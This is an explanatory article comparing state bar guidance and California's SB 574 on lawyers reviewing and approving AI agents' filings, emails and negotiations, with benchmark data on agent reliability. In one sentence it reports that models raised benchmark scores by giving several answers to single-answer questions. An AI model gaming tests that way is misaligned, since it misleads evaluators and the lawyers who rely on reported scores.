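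An agent with permission to send email raises a similar problem. If it attaches the wrong client's file to a message, the lawyer has still intentionally turned on a system that could send client files without asking, even though the lawyer will argue that the agent chose the attachment. The analogy is imperfect because a listening speaker exposes every conversation near it, while an agent may send a thousand messages correctly before making a mistake. Still, the analogy gives a Washington lawyer good reason to withhold that permission or to require approval before the agent sends any message with an attachment.

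On intake chatbots, the committee suggests lawyers consider disclaimers and explain whether the information visitors supply will be confidential. It does not mention approving what the chatbot does. A firm in Portland, Oregon, therefore has advice from its own bar to approve an intake agent's autonomous actions, but a firm using the same agent across the river in Vancouver, Washington, does not.

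The committee does not require a record of a lawyer's review. The closest it comes is saying that, if the circumstances call for discussing AI with a client, the engagement agreement is a logical place to record the discussion, the client's instructions and any consent. It also considers an AI policy handbook best practice for a firm. These documents would show what the firm planned and what the client agreed to, but not whether anyone checked a particular email.

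### Alabama and New York

Alabama's 2026 opinion extends to agentic tools, as the National Law Review noted. It applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision, candor, reasonable fees and communication with clients, which the Alabama State Bar lists in *Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* (2026).

The opinion's central principle is that lawyers remain fully responsible for work done with AI, but this does not by itself establish what they must approve. A lawyer can accept full responsibility for scheduling emails and still let an agent send them unread, as with an experienced secretary. An approval requirement is meant to stop mistakes from reaching anyone, not just to settle who answers for them.

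New York's guidelines have a more specific provision, Guideline 9E, titled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act." The New York State Bar Association put it in the group on supervision, after guidelines on supervising lawyers, nonlawyers, vendors and "automated systems." The phrase "Systems Authorized to Act" suggests that a product's label matters less than what the lawyer has allowed it to do. An AI research assistant that gains permission to send email would then be a system authorized to act, even if its vendor never calls it an agent.

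The guideline begins on page 15 of a 96-page document and the next one begins on page 16, so there is little room for a detailed procedure. The commentary on supervision is roughly 12 pages long. The glossary has separate entries for "agentic AI", "AI agent" and "consequential use", and the last term also appears in the title of a guideline on bias and reliability. A separate guideline on the unauthorized practice of law covers public-facing systems, so a New York firm with an intake agent would need to consult both guidelines.

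Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that the association's stated aims include ensuring that legal decisions are "in human hands." That aim is compatible with letting a lawyer decide in advance what an agent may send, requiring the lawyer to approve each message, or having the lawyer set the legal position and leave the wording to the agent. Neither the aim nor the title of 9E settles which actions need approval, which are off limits, or whether the lawyer must keep a record, and California's or Oregon's answers may not apply to a New York lawyer.

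The guidelines do not amend New York's rules. *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article from the privacy-software company Captain Compliance, argues that the guidelines still matter because they show firms how bar leaders expect existing duties to apply to agentic tools.

### Does Rule 5.3 cover the agent or its provider?

Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise nonlawyers, but state bars apply it differently. Washington's committee applies it to people and companies, so lawyers must train staff who use AI tools and evaluate the contractual assurances and technical safeguards that vendors offer. The committee treats the tool's own work mainly under the duties of competence, diligence and candor.

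Oregon's opinion is harder to classify. Most of its discussion of Rule 5.3 covers reference checks, security policies and the vendor's hiring practices, which supports the view of NWSidebar, the Washington bar's blog, that lawyers must supervise the provider. But the bar also relies on Rule 5.3 when it recommends human approval of a chatbot's autonomous actions. Checking a vendor's references would not stop an agent from sending an unreviewed engagement letter.

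The two passages can be reconciled. The lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the provider's service fits the lawyer's own duties, and when that service is software that acts by itself, one way to do so is to approve its actions. On this view, Rule 5.3 covers the agent indirectly, through the company that supplies it.

The indirect route fails when there is no provider to supervise, as when a lawyer downloads a model, runs it on an office computer and builds an intake agent around it. If Rule 5.3 covers only providers, it would impose no duty on that lawyer, even though a homemade agent may well be riskier than a commercial one. If the agent relies on another company's model over the internet, Oregon's bar would have the lawyer investigate that company too, because it wants lawyers to look at the businesses behind a vendor's product.

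Florida's 2024 opinion seems to apply more directly. According to JD Supra, it requires lawyers to ensure that a generative AI tool's actions are consistent with their own professional obligations, even when a third party manages and operates the tool. New York's guidelines may take a similar approach, since Guideline 9D groups automated systems with nonlawyers and vendors.

California avoids the problem by basing the duty to supervise agents on competence, which also covers agents that lawyers build themselves. But California lawyers violate the competence rule only if they fail repeatedly or their conduct is worse than ordinary negligence. Washington's competence rule has no such threshold, so a single careless approval could in principle violate it. Classifying the agent therefore matters less in Washington, because the competence rule already covers most of what Rule 5.3 would add.

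### How the texts compare

The texts from California, Oregon and Washington do not require a lawyer to document the review of an agent's work. Robert's account of the Florida draft, the titles of New York's guidelines and Alabama's general principle do not establish whether those three states require it.

Only Oregon's bar recommends that a lawyer approve autonomous actions in general, and it recommends this as a precaution for marketing and intake chatbots. California states that lawyers remain responsible for approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings," which covers more kinds of work but does not require an agent to stop before each action. So none of these three texts requires prior approval of every autonomous action by every kind of agent.

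| Bar and status | Approval of an agent's actions | Off limits | Record of review | Basis of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, advisory (May 2026) | Required before any document goes to court; human review for client information sent outside | Filing autonomously or speaking for the lawyer in court matters | Not required | Competence (Rule 1.1), for supervising agents |
| Oregon, advisory (February 2026) | "Prudent" for a chatbot's autonomous actions | Legal advice from a chatbot | Not required | Rule 5.3, mainly through the provider |
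| Washington, advisory (2025) | No separate provision for agents | Ceding professional judgment to AI | Not required | Competence, diligence and candor; Rule 5.3 for staff and vendors |
| Florida, proposed (December 2026) | Unclear outside the banned tasks | Depositions, negotiating claims, work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York, advisory (October 2026) | Unclear from the title of Guideline 9E | Unclear | Unclear | Guidelines on supervision |
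| Alabama, advisory (2026) | Unclear from the general principle | Unclear | Unclear | Existing duties, including competence and supervision |

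## When review becomes a binding duty, and what happens if it is skipped

The bar texts compared above are advisory, and Florida's is still a draft. But courts and disciplinary bodies can apply older rules and statutes that don't mention AI to fine or discipline a lawyer who skips a review. In California, the governor signed SB 574, a statute on lawyers' use of generative AI, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The State Bar of California's proposed comments on its Rules of Professional Conduct are still drafts.

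### What already binds a lawyer who files

Section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, motion or similar paper. By presenting a paper to the court, the attorney certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support, or are likely to after further investigation, and that its legal arguments are not frivolous. The attorney must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the section as existing law in its analysis of SB 574, which amends it. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, reproduces the full amended section.

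An attorney can present a paper by signing, filing or submitting it, or by relying on it later in argument. Suppose the agent that is seeking two more weeks to answer a complaint misreads opposing counsel's reply. It writes in the motion that the other side consents, adds the lawyer's electronic signature and files the motion. The lawyer could argue that the agent, not the lawyer, presented it. That argument would be hard to win if the lawyer gave the agent the signature and access to the filing site. If the court rejected the argument, the lawyer would have certified the motion without making any inquiry.

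A lawyer probably can't make the reasonable inquiry into a motion that Section 128.7 requires without reading it, although the section doesn't expressly require lawyers to approve an agent's filings. The duty also extends beyond the person who signs. In an emailed advisory on AI in the spring of 2026, the State Bar of California reminded managers and supervisors that they must have reasonable policies, training and oversight, so that AI does not replace "appropriate legal analysis, supervision, or quality control."

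"Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule," from the State Bar of Wisconsin's ethics column, covers a Florida rule under which a lawyer's signature on a pleading amounts to a statement that the lawyer verified the authorities in it. If an agent signs and files for a lawyer who has checked nothing, that statement is false even if every case cited is real. This binding rule is about citations rather than agents. Florida's proposed bans on agents in depositions and negotiations, which Robert reported, would be only advisory.

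### California's proposed rule comments

COPRAC, the State Bar committee that drafts California's ethics rules, approved its first set of AI comments on March 13, 2026. The most demanding comment, on competence, said that a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawNext (2026), a legal technology news site, noted that the comment made no exception for routine or low-stakes work. If an agent drafted fifty scheduling emails a day, the lawyer would have had to review each one.

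After a first round of public comment, COPRAC replaced that sentence on June 12. The new version requires a lawyer to "exercise professional judgment over all aspects of that use," including inputs and outputs. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the revision as broadening the competence requirements. It does so in one respect, because "all aspects" can include matters other than outputs, such as which files an agent may open and whether it may send email.

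In another respect, the June version requires less, because it drops the words "independently review, verify". It expressly requires lawyers to verify only the legal authorities they cite to a court, a client or another party. A lawyer might now exercise professional judgment by deciding that an agent's appointment reminders need no individual check, which the March draft would not have allowed.

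| Rule | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (1.1) | Review and verify any output used for a client | Professional judgment over "all aspects" of the use; verify cited authorities |
| Communication (1.4) | Inform the client if the technology poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Keep evaluating whether to inform the client; no stated trigger |
| Confidentiality (1.6) | Exposing information to an AI tool "reveals" it if this creates a material risk of misuse | Same, but the risk must be substantial |
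| Candor (3.3) | Verify cited authorities before submission | Unchanged |
| Firm management (5.1) | Make reasonable efforts to have policies on AI | Unchanged |
| Nonlawyer assistants (5.3) | Instruct and supervise staff in their use of technology | Unchanged |

Stephens criticized the comments for never mentioning agentic AI and thinks COPRAC left the term out deliberately, on the theory that AI only sharpens duties lawyers already have. Stephens's column came out in July but quotes the March wording, and its main argument is about the word "output." If the word means only the final product, a lawyer can comply and still miss errors in the agent's intermediate steps. If it means every step, the lawyer has to redo the work by hand, and the agent is of little use. Stephens also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight. The comment on Rule 5.3 doesn't answer this, because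 it covers staff who use AI, not AI that does staff work.

Stephens raises one possible solution, an exception for agents under which thoroughly verifying the final output would be enough. That might work for a research memo, but it would not work for the extension request, because the agent has already emailed opposing counsel by the time the lawyer checks the motion.

Morris, the litigator who commented on the June draft, defends COPRAC's decision not to write a separate AI rule. Morris argues that such a rule would depend on "a transient definition of a particular technology," whereas the duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision will outlast today's products and terminology. According to LawNext, the March draft covered agents implicitly. If an agent researches and drafts a brief with little oversight, the lawyer has the same duty to verify it as any other brief.

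This is a good answer to the complaint that agents are missing from the draft, but it leaves open Stephens's harder question of when a lawyer should check an agent's work. COPRAC could keep the general sentence and still add that a lawyer should approve an agent's messages to opposing counsel before they go out. Morris supports the general approach but also asked for more detail on approvals, so the two writers disagree less than it first appears.

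The second round of public comment on the AI amendments closed in August, and they have since gone out for a third. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists a deadline of January 12, 2027. The bar's Board of Trustees would then have to approve the amendments and the Supreme Court would have to adopt them, so SB 574 will almost certainly take effect first.

Comments are not themselves a basis for discipline in California, so LawNext overstated the amendments' effect when it wrote that they would make AI-specific duties "part of the enforceable rules." Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* more accurately describes the amendments as an elaboration of existing duties.

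### What SB 574 requires

SB 574 is a statute, so the Supreme Court does not need to adopt it. The Assembly passed it 75 to 0 on August 31, 2026, and the Senate agreed to the final text 39 to 0 the same day. The main provisions for lawyers are a new section 6068.1 of the Business and Professions Code and an addition to section 128.7 on citations.

The statute applies to any AI system that "can generate derived synthetic content," such as text, that resembles its training data. It doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers an agent built on a language model, even while the agent is only uploading a file, because the test is what the system can do. It doesn't cover a simple program that uploads documents on a schedule, although that program could also file the wrong document. Morris's warning about definitions applies here, since a future agent that worked differently might fall outside the statute's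 definition.

Under section 6068.1, a lawyer who uses generative AI to assist in the practice of law must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of its outputs and to correct errors in any material the lawyer uses. The section does not specify when the lawyer must do this, so it does not expressly require a lawyer to check an email before an AI agent sends it by itself, even though checking it afterwards would do the recipient little good.

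The lawyer must also not enter confidential or other nonpublic information into a system unless access is limited to the lawyer and authorized people who are obliged to keep it confidential. The word "enter" fits a chatbot better than an agent, which can open a client's files without anyone typing anything. But a lawyer who connected the agent to those files would have trouble arguing that this did not count as entering the information.

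A third duty is to disclose the use of generative AI to the court "for all documents submitted to the court." The section does not cover how to make the disclosure, or whether using an agent only to work out a filing deadline would trigger it. A judge can learn from the disclosure that a lawyer used AI, but not whether anyone checked the result.

### The citation rule

The addition to section 128.7 is stricter. No paper filed in any court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified." According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this applies to every citation, whether it came from AI, an associate, a paralegal or an old brief (reported in Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*).

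An earlier version of SB 574 required the responsible attorney to "personally read and verify" each citation. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that legislators dropped the word "read" late in the process and changed "the attorney" to "an attorney." If two lawyers are responsible for a filing, either can do the checking, but a paralegal or a second AI system can't do it for them. Dropping "read" may make little practical difference. Holland & Knight thinks reasonable verification may include confirming that a case exists, is still good law and supports the point, and it is hard to confirm that a case supports the point without reading at least part of it.

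For an agent that drafts and files briefs, this amounts to a binding review requirement. The agent must not file until a responsible attorney has checked the citations. If it files first, the paper violates the rule even if all the citations are correct. This requirement is narrower than the bar's Practical Guidance, which calls for a lawyer to review and approve the whole document. An extension motion that cites no authorities would not trigger the citation rule, but the lawyer would still have to make a reasonable inquiry into its factual claims and take reasonable steps to verify what the agent wrote.

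### The ban on delegating the practice of law

The broadest provision reads, "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law."

Before the bill passed, Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer, argued in *California SB 574* (2026) that this could be "an existential threat" to legal AI in California. Fraser reasoned that the sentence is a prohibition with no exception for work that a lawyer supervises, and that California courts have read "the practice of law" broadly. In *People v. Merchants Protective Corp.* (1922), the court accepted a definition that included legal advice and the preparation of legal instruments and contracts. A later decision treated software as practicing law when it gave customized suggestions on how to complete certain court filings. If drafting a contract is the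 practice of law and a lawyer may not delegate it even under supervision, then AI can do little beyond clerical work.

The Governor of California's signing announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the ban more narrowly, as a limit on "fully handing over" a lawyer's central tasks to AI, such as writing briefs and exercising legal judgment. Holland & Knight likewise thinks AI can help with research, drafting and correspondence as long as attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment behind the work.

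The statute's wording supports the narrower reading. Immediately after the ban, section 6068.1 sets conditions for lawyers who use generative AI "to assist in the practice of law," which would make little sense if all such assistance were illegal. SB 574 also forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part" of their decision-making to AI. Legislators left those two words out of the ban for lawyers, which suggests that they meant to let lawyers delegate some of the work.

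On this reading, a lawyer can revise and approve a letter of advice that an agent drafted. Letting the agent advise a client whose questions no lawyer sees would be delegation. An intake agent that tells callers which court form they need is riskier than it looks, given the decision on customized suggestions. Negotiation is harder to classify. If a lawyer sets a ceiling of $60,000 and the agent chooses each offer, the lawyer has made only one of the decisions, and the statute gives no test for how many the lawyer has to make.

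Fraser also questioned whether the legislature should regulate this at all, since the Supreme Court issues the rules of professional conduct and courts admit lawyers to practice. Fraser left the question open because the legislature can act to protect consumers, and false citations might count as a matter of either consumer protection or lawyer regulation. A challenge on this ground would have to address the California statutes that already impose duties on lawyers, including a strict duty to keep clients' confidences. A new statutory duty would therefore not be unusual, though a court might still object to a ban as broad as the one Fraser fears.

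Section 6068.1 has no penalty of its own. It follows section 6068, which lists the duties of California attorneys, so the State Bar will probably enforce it through ordinary discipline.

### Sanctions and discipline so far

Breaking the citation rule can lead to sanctions because the rule is part of section 128.7. A court may order a lawyer to take corrective steps, such as completing a course, or to pay a penalty or the other side's legal fees, but only as far as needed to deter a repeat. When the other side brings the motion for sanctions, the law firm is normally jointly responsible. The court cannot fine the client for a lawyer's unverified citations.

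Lawyers normally get a chance to avoid sanctions. The side seeking them must serve its motion and wait 21 days before filing it, and cannot file it if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time. A lawyer who learns that an agent has filed an unread brief should therefore withdraw it quickly.

In September 2026, a Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for filing several motions that cited nonexistent cases and fabricated quotes generated by AI, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. One cent more would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar, so the judge presumably chose the amount to punish the lawyer without automatically involving the disciplinary authorities.

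In September 2025, a California appeals court imposed a harsher penalty, fining a lawyer $10,000 over a filing that cited invented cases. The law firm Reed Smith counted it among more than 200 cases nationwide in which attorneys had submitted briefs with hallucinated authorities.

The State Bar has also begun disciplinary proceedings. In July 2026, a State Bar judge explained why an attorney accused of using nonexistent, AI-drafted citations could not enter the bar's alternative discipline program, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reported. The program is for lawyers with substance abuse or mental health problems, and relying on a chatbot does not qualify. The attorney had offered no grounds for a referral, and the judge doubted that any could exist. The decision left the case in the ordinary disciplinary process without settling whether the attorney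 committed misconduct.

All three cases are about the contents of a court paper. The reports do not mention an agent that filed or sent something without a lawyer's approval, and it is unclear whether any court or disciplinary body has yet dealt with such an agent.

The candor rule would be harder to apply in such a case because it forbids *knowingly* making a false statement to a court, and a lawyer whose agent filed an unread motion can truthfully claim not to have known what was in it. The rule would clearly apply only once the lawyer learned of the false statement and failed to correct it. The bar would have a better case under California's competence rule, which recklessness is enough to violate, because giving an agent a filing password and never looking at what it files is plausibly reckless. From January, the bar could also rely on SB 574, because neither the delegation ban nor the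 citation rule makes an exception for a lawyer who did not know what the agent was doing.

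## The first reason: agents make mistakes that are hard to undo

State bars have two main reasons for wanting a lawyer to review an agent's work before the agent acts. The first is that agents make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are impossible to fully undo.

### How the bars describe the risk

The State Bar of California's Practical Guidance warns that generative AI can produce false, incomplete or invented text that sounds confident, and that using an agent can increase this risk. Because an agent has standing access to email and client files, those errors can cause harm in more ways.

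Errors can compound when an agent uses the result of one step as the starting point for the next, though the bar does not explain how this happens. If the agent takes the wrong deadline from a court order, it asks opposing counsel for an extension from the wrong date and repeats that date in the motion, which is then flawed even if the agent carries out every later step correctly.

The State Bar of California's *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026) lists outdated and incomplete legal authorities as errors, along with invented citations. It also tells lawyers to take responsibility for the "substance and timing" of what they file and send. Timing is a bigger concern with agents because they can send a document on their own, while a lawyer who copies text from a chatbot still decides when to send it.

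Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), by the lawyer Cathy Gellis, treats unreliable output and the mishandling of client data as two separate problems with lawyers' use of AI. An agent can cause both with a single mistake, such as attaching the wrong memo to an email and revealing a client's confidential information.

### Why acting is riskier than drafting

Early research on legal AI tools focused mostly on hallucinations, which a lawyer can catch by checking the text. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that once AI can act, lawyers must also control what it is allowed to do. Fixing a bad draft takes the lawyer some time, but an agent's mistake can harm the client before the lawyer knows about it.

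A lawyer can withdraw or correct a filed brief, and in California doing so quickly may avoid sanctions. But the judge and the other side may already have read it. If the agent files a defective document on the day it is due, the corrected version may be late.

A mistaken settlement offer can be harder to undo. If an agent offers $60,000 when the client authorized $40,000, the other side may accept before the lawyer notices, and the client may then have to go to court to get out of the deal. Even if the lawyer withdraws the offer in time, the other side has seen the higher figure and will probably bargain with it in mind.

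In federal proceedings, a client can keep the privilege over an accidentally disclosed document if the lawyer took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to fix it. A lawyer who let an agent send attachments unchecked would have trouble showing that they took reasonable steps. Even if a court orders the other side to return the document, they will still know what it revealed about the client's strategy.

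Some internal actions are also hard to reverse. An agent that tidies a client's folder might delete emails that the client has a duty to preserve for a lawsuit. But many external actions are easy to fix, such as proposing the wrong time for a call. Whether an action is internal or external is therefore only a rough guide to how much damage it can do.

### How small errors add up

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and gets each step right 98% of the time. Suppose also that an error in one step does not change the chance of an error in another. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%, so about a third of runs would contain at least one error.

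Suppose a lawyer checks the finished work and catches and rejects 80% of the faulty runs. The other 20%, about 7% of all runs, get through, so about one in eleven approved runs contains an error. Without any check, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time for 99% of runs to be free of errors.

The final check also comes too late for some errors. If the agent emails opposing counsel at step 5, a lawyer who reviews the work after step 20 may discover the mistake but cannot stop the email.

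Real errors are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, all the errors would fall in the same runs, so 98% of runs would be clean and the other 2% would be wrong at every step. Correlation reduces the number of faulty runs, and a lawyer would probably notice a run in which everything was wrong. But a single misread fact can also produce documents that agree with one another. If the email, the calendar entry and the motion all give the same wrong date, a lawyer who only compares them will find no problem, and the check might catch far fewer than 80% of the faulty runs.

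If the agent found and fixed half of its errors before they mattered, the error rate per step would fall to 1%, about 82% of runs would be clean, and fewer than 4% would get past the lawyer with an error. This is realistic, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of AI models' progress on long tasks to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But some mistakes can't be fixed this way, because an agent that can recalculate a deadline still can't take back an email it has already sent.

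### What tests of legal work show

The company Vals AI ran two studies in 2025 comparing AI tools with lawyers. The first, in February, tested tools from four vendors on tasks such as summarizing documents and redlining (marking up) contracts. The lawyers did best at redlining and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The tools beat the lawyers on easy cases but did worse on complex ones.

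In the second study, *VLAIR*, Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to three legal research products and ChatGPT. All four scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of one another (LawSites, 2025). The legal news site Mondaq pointed out that most of the questions seemed to be direct, with a single answer, and that they took a person less than an hour. The study is good evidence that AI can answer such questions, but it does not show how often an agent would complete a 20-step task.

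Newer benchmarks, or standardized tests, come closer to an agent's work. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The test had 480 tasks, a third of them legal, set in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of more than 160 files each (Epoch AI, *APEX-Agents*). The researchers' company, Mercor, revised the test in September (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*).

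Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* describes one legal task in which the agent must work out the maximum liability of two companies under the Oil Pollution Act after an accident at sea. The agent has a summary of claims, the law and a survey of the ship. It must then write a memo that gives both figures and concludes that they are equal. An agent that gets only one figure right earns partial credit but fails the task.

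Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, built a larger benchmark from real client matters. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes 1,749 public tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 100,000 grading criteria written by practicing lawyers. In one task, the agent reviews the files for a fictional $458 million acquisition, finds the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and writes a memo for the board. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion, and this memo has 57. According to LawSites (2026), Harvey's rationale is that a memo that catches eight of ten material risks is not 80% useful, because the two it misses could cause the deal to fail.

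The most recent scores for Harvey's benchmark are in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which covers 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private.

| Test | Legal sample | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research, October 2025 (Vals AI) | 200 questions | All four AI products beat the lawyers |
| Corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents, October 2026 (Mercor) | 160 tasks | 73.4% of tasks fully correct on the first try; 88.9% with partial credit |
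| Harvey's benchmark, November 2026 (Vals AI) | 120 private tasks | 27.1% of tasks fully correct; 96.3% of criteria met |

The last row resembles the illustrative example because the best agent met almost every criterion but completed barely a quarter of the tasks. The public tasks average at least 57 criteria each. If the private tasks are similar, an agent that met each criterion independently 96.3% of the time would complete only about 12% of them. The best agent completed more than twice that share, so the errors do seem to cluster in certain tasks.

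Bennett and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 on all four attempts, the best result of any model. The highest score for a single attempt was 68.6%. If a model had that chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would succeed four times in a row only 22% of the time. Some tasks are evidently easy for a given model and others are consistently hard. A firm can therefore learn something by testing an agent on the firm's own work, but running the agent twice and comparing the answers will not reveal an error that it makes every time.

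The 27% figure probably understates how often the best agent's work would be usable. Some missed criteria may be minor, and the AI models that grade the work can mark correct answers wrong. Bennett and colleagues put the false negative rate of their AI grader at 8%, which seems to mean that it marked 8% of correct answers wrong. Even with a 1% rate, a grader would fail almost half of all perfect submissions on a task with 57 criteria. Vals AI had to rerun its test after Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met.

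The rankings also vary a great deal between tests. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Mercor's corporate law tasks but completed only 7% of Harvey's, so a firm cannot assume that a model that does well on one test will be reliable on the firm's own matters.

Harvey's benchmark also does not measure the risk that worries the bars most, that an agent will do something like email the wrong person or file a paper in the wrong case. Agents cannot make these mistakes in the test because Vals AI lets them read, write and edit files but disables internet access. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 49.5% on RedlineBench, which simulates several rounds of contract negotiation. That score gives some support to Florida's proposed ban on letting agents negotiate claims, though negotiating a contract differs from settling a lawsuit.

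A bad habit can also do more harm in an action than in a draft. In July, Mercor found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to a question that had only one. A lawyer who gets a draft with two settlement figures can delete one, but an agent that emails both to opposing counsel has told the other side how much room there is to bargain.

### What a long time horizon does not show

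*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon would therefore fail about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours, even though such a result can make an agent look ready to work unsupervised.

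No lawyer could responsibly file papers that were right only half the time. In January, METR (2026) warned that an AI's time horizon does not mean people can delegate every shorter task to it. For some tasks, including many court filings, reliability is critical and the result is hard to check, so they are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because measuring the latter accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Harvey's private set is also too small to measure reliability that high. An agent with a true success rate of 98% would have a 9% chance of a perfect score on 120 tasks, so a perfect score would not firmly establish a higher success rate.

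A rough calculation shows how much the required reliability matters. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with success falling as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. If the curve uses a logarithmic scale for time, extending it puts the 98% horizon at between six and seven minutes. This is an illustration, not a METR estimate, and it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In March, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models. Doubling the 80% horizon in this example to four hours, with the 50% horizon unchanged, raises the 98% horizon to about 46 minutes.

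METR's tasks also differ from legal work. Most are software, machine learning or cybersecurity problems with clear goals that a computer can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Deciding whether opposing counsel's "let me ask my client" amounts to consent is a messy task. Filing through a court's website can also require an agent to use a computer visually, as a person does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for this kind of computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. They were growing at a similar rate, so the absolute lengths are now out of date, but the size of the gap makes a horizon for coding poor evidence about filing.

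### If agents become more reliable than junior staff

One objection is that agents are improving quickly and may soon make fewer mistakes than the people whose work they take over. In January 2026, the best model completed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks on the first try, according to TechInformed. By November, the top score across the three professions was 84.2%, according to Mercor. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Mercor made the tasks clearer in the meantime, which raised scores. But clearer tasks are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

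How agents compare with junior lawyers is less clear. The leaderboards for Harvey's benchmark include no human scores, and a first-year associate might also struggle to meet all 57 criteria for the acquisition memo. Mercor writes that senior corporate lawyers still outperform agents on precise legal work, but it gives no scores for them either. Mercor also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it offers firms custom tests graded by its network of lawyers.

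Even if agents make fewer errors than junior staff, that alone would not justify letting them file unreviewed briefs, because partners generally read a first-year associate's brief before it goes to court. A lower error rate would be a better reason to let agents send routine scheduling emails, which many firms already let junior staff send without approval.

How many mistakes an agent makes depends on how many actions it takes as well as its error rate. An agent that makes half as many errors per email as a paralegal but sends ten times as many emails will make five times as many errors. A paralegal's misunderstanding usually affects only the cases they work on, but if a firm uses the same agent on every matter, a flawed update could introduce the same mistake into hundreds of cases overnight.

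People also tend to look for instructions when a task is unclear, but some agents do this much more often than others. In the APEX-Agents 1.1 tests, some of the information the agents needed was in messages from simulated colleagues, and the agents were told it might be there. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only about 15%. An agent that doesn't search the messages could miss a client's note forbidding any settlement without an apology.

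A better way to decide when approval is worthwhile is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. In this illustration, a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a review catches 80% of errors. Checking a scheduling email takes one minute and costs $5, and fixing a mistake in one costs $200. Checking a motion takes ten minutes and costs $50, and a serious mistake in one costs the client $100,000.

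Approving the emails is then worthwhile only if the agent gets more than about 3% of them wrong, while approving the motions is worthwhile if it makes a serious mistake in more than one motion in 1,600. If the agent's error rate fell from 5% to 0.1% on both tasks, the firm could stop requiring approval for the emails but should keep requiring it for the motions. As agents become more reliable, the case for approving low-stakes, reversible actions therefore weakens long before the case for approving filings, settlement offers or the release of privileged documents.

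California's guidance calls for a lawyer to approve every court filing, even if the agent makes a serious mistake in only one motion in 10,000. At that rate, the ten-minute review would prevent an average loss of only $8 per motion, so the requirement would need a justification other than the agent's unreliability.

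## The second reason: the lawyer must make the decisions

Even if agents never made mistakes, state bars would still have a reason to want lawyers to review the agents' work. A client hires a lawyer to make decisions as well as to produce correct documents. The lawyer holds a license, owes the client loyalty and can face discipline. Under Model Rule 1.2, the client sets the goals and decides whether to settle, while the lawyer consults the client and decides how to reach those goals. If an agent decides how to reach them instead, the client isn't getting what they hired the lawyer for, even if the result is good.

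### How an agent can shape strategy without making a mistake

The State Bar of California argues in its Practical Guidance that competence takes more than catching hallucinations, because the lawyer "(and not the technology)" has to keep control of strategy. The bar is concerned that agents can "sequence legal steps" and "prioritize issues" without constant prompting, so automated processes may shape decisions that belong to the lawyer.

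Suppose a client who has lost a job has three possible claims: discrimination, retaliation and unpaid overtime. An agent reads the file, ranks the claims by how much money each might bring, and drafts a demand letter that leads with discrimination and leaves overtime to the last paragraph. Every statement in the letter is true, but the overtime claim is the easiest to prove, and the client has told the lawyer by phone that they need money by spring. A lawyer writing the letter from scratch might have led with overtime to get a quick settlement, but a lawyer reviewing a polished draft may correct its wording without considering whether it should lead with a different claim.

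The same can happen with evidence. If an agent picks 40 documents out of 10,000 for a lawyer to read before a deposition, the lawyer still chooses the questions, but knows the case mainly through those 40.

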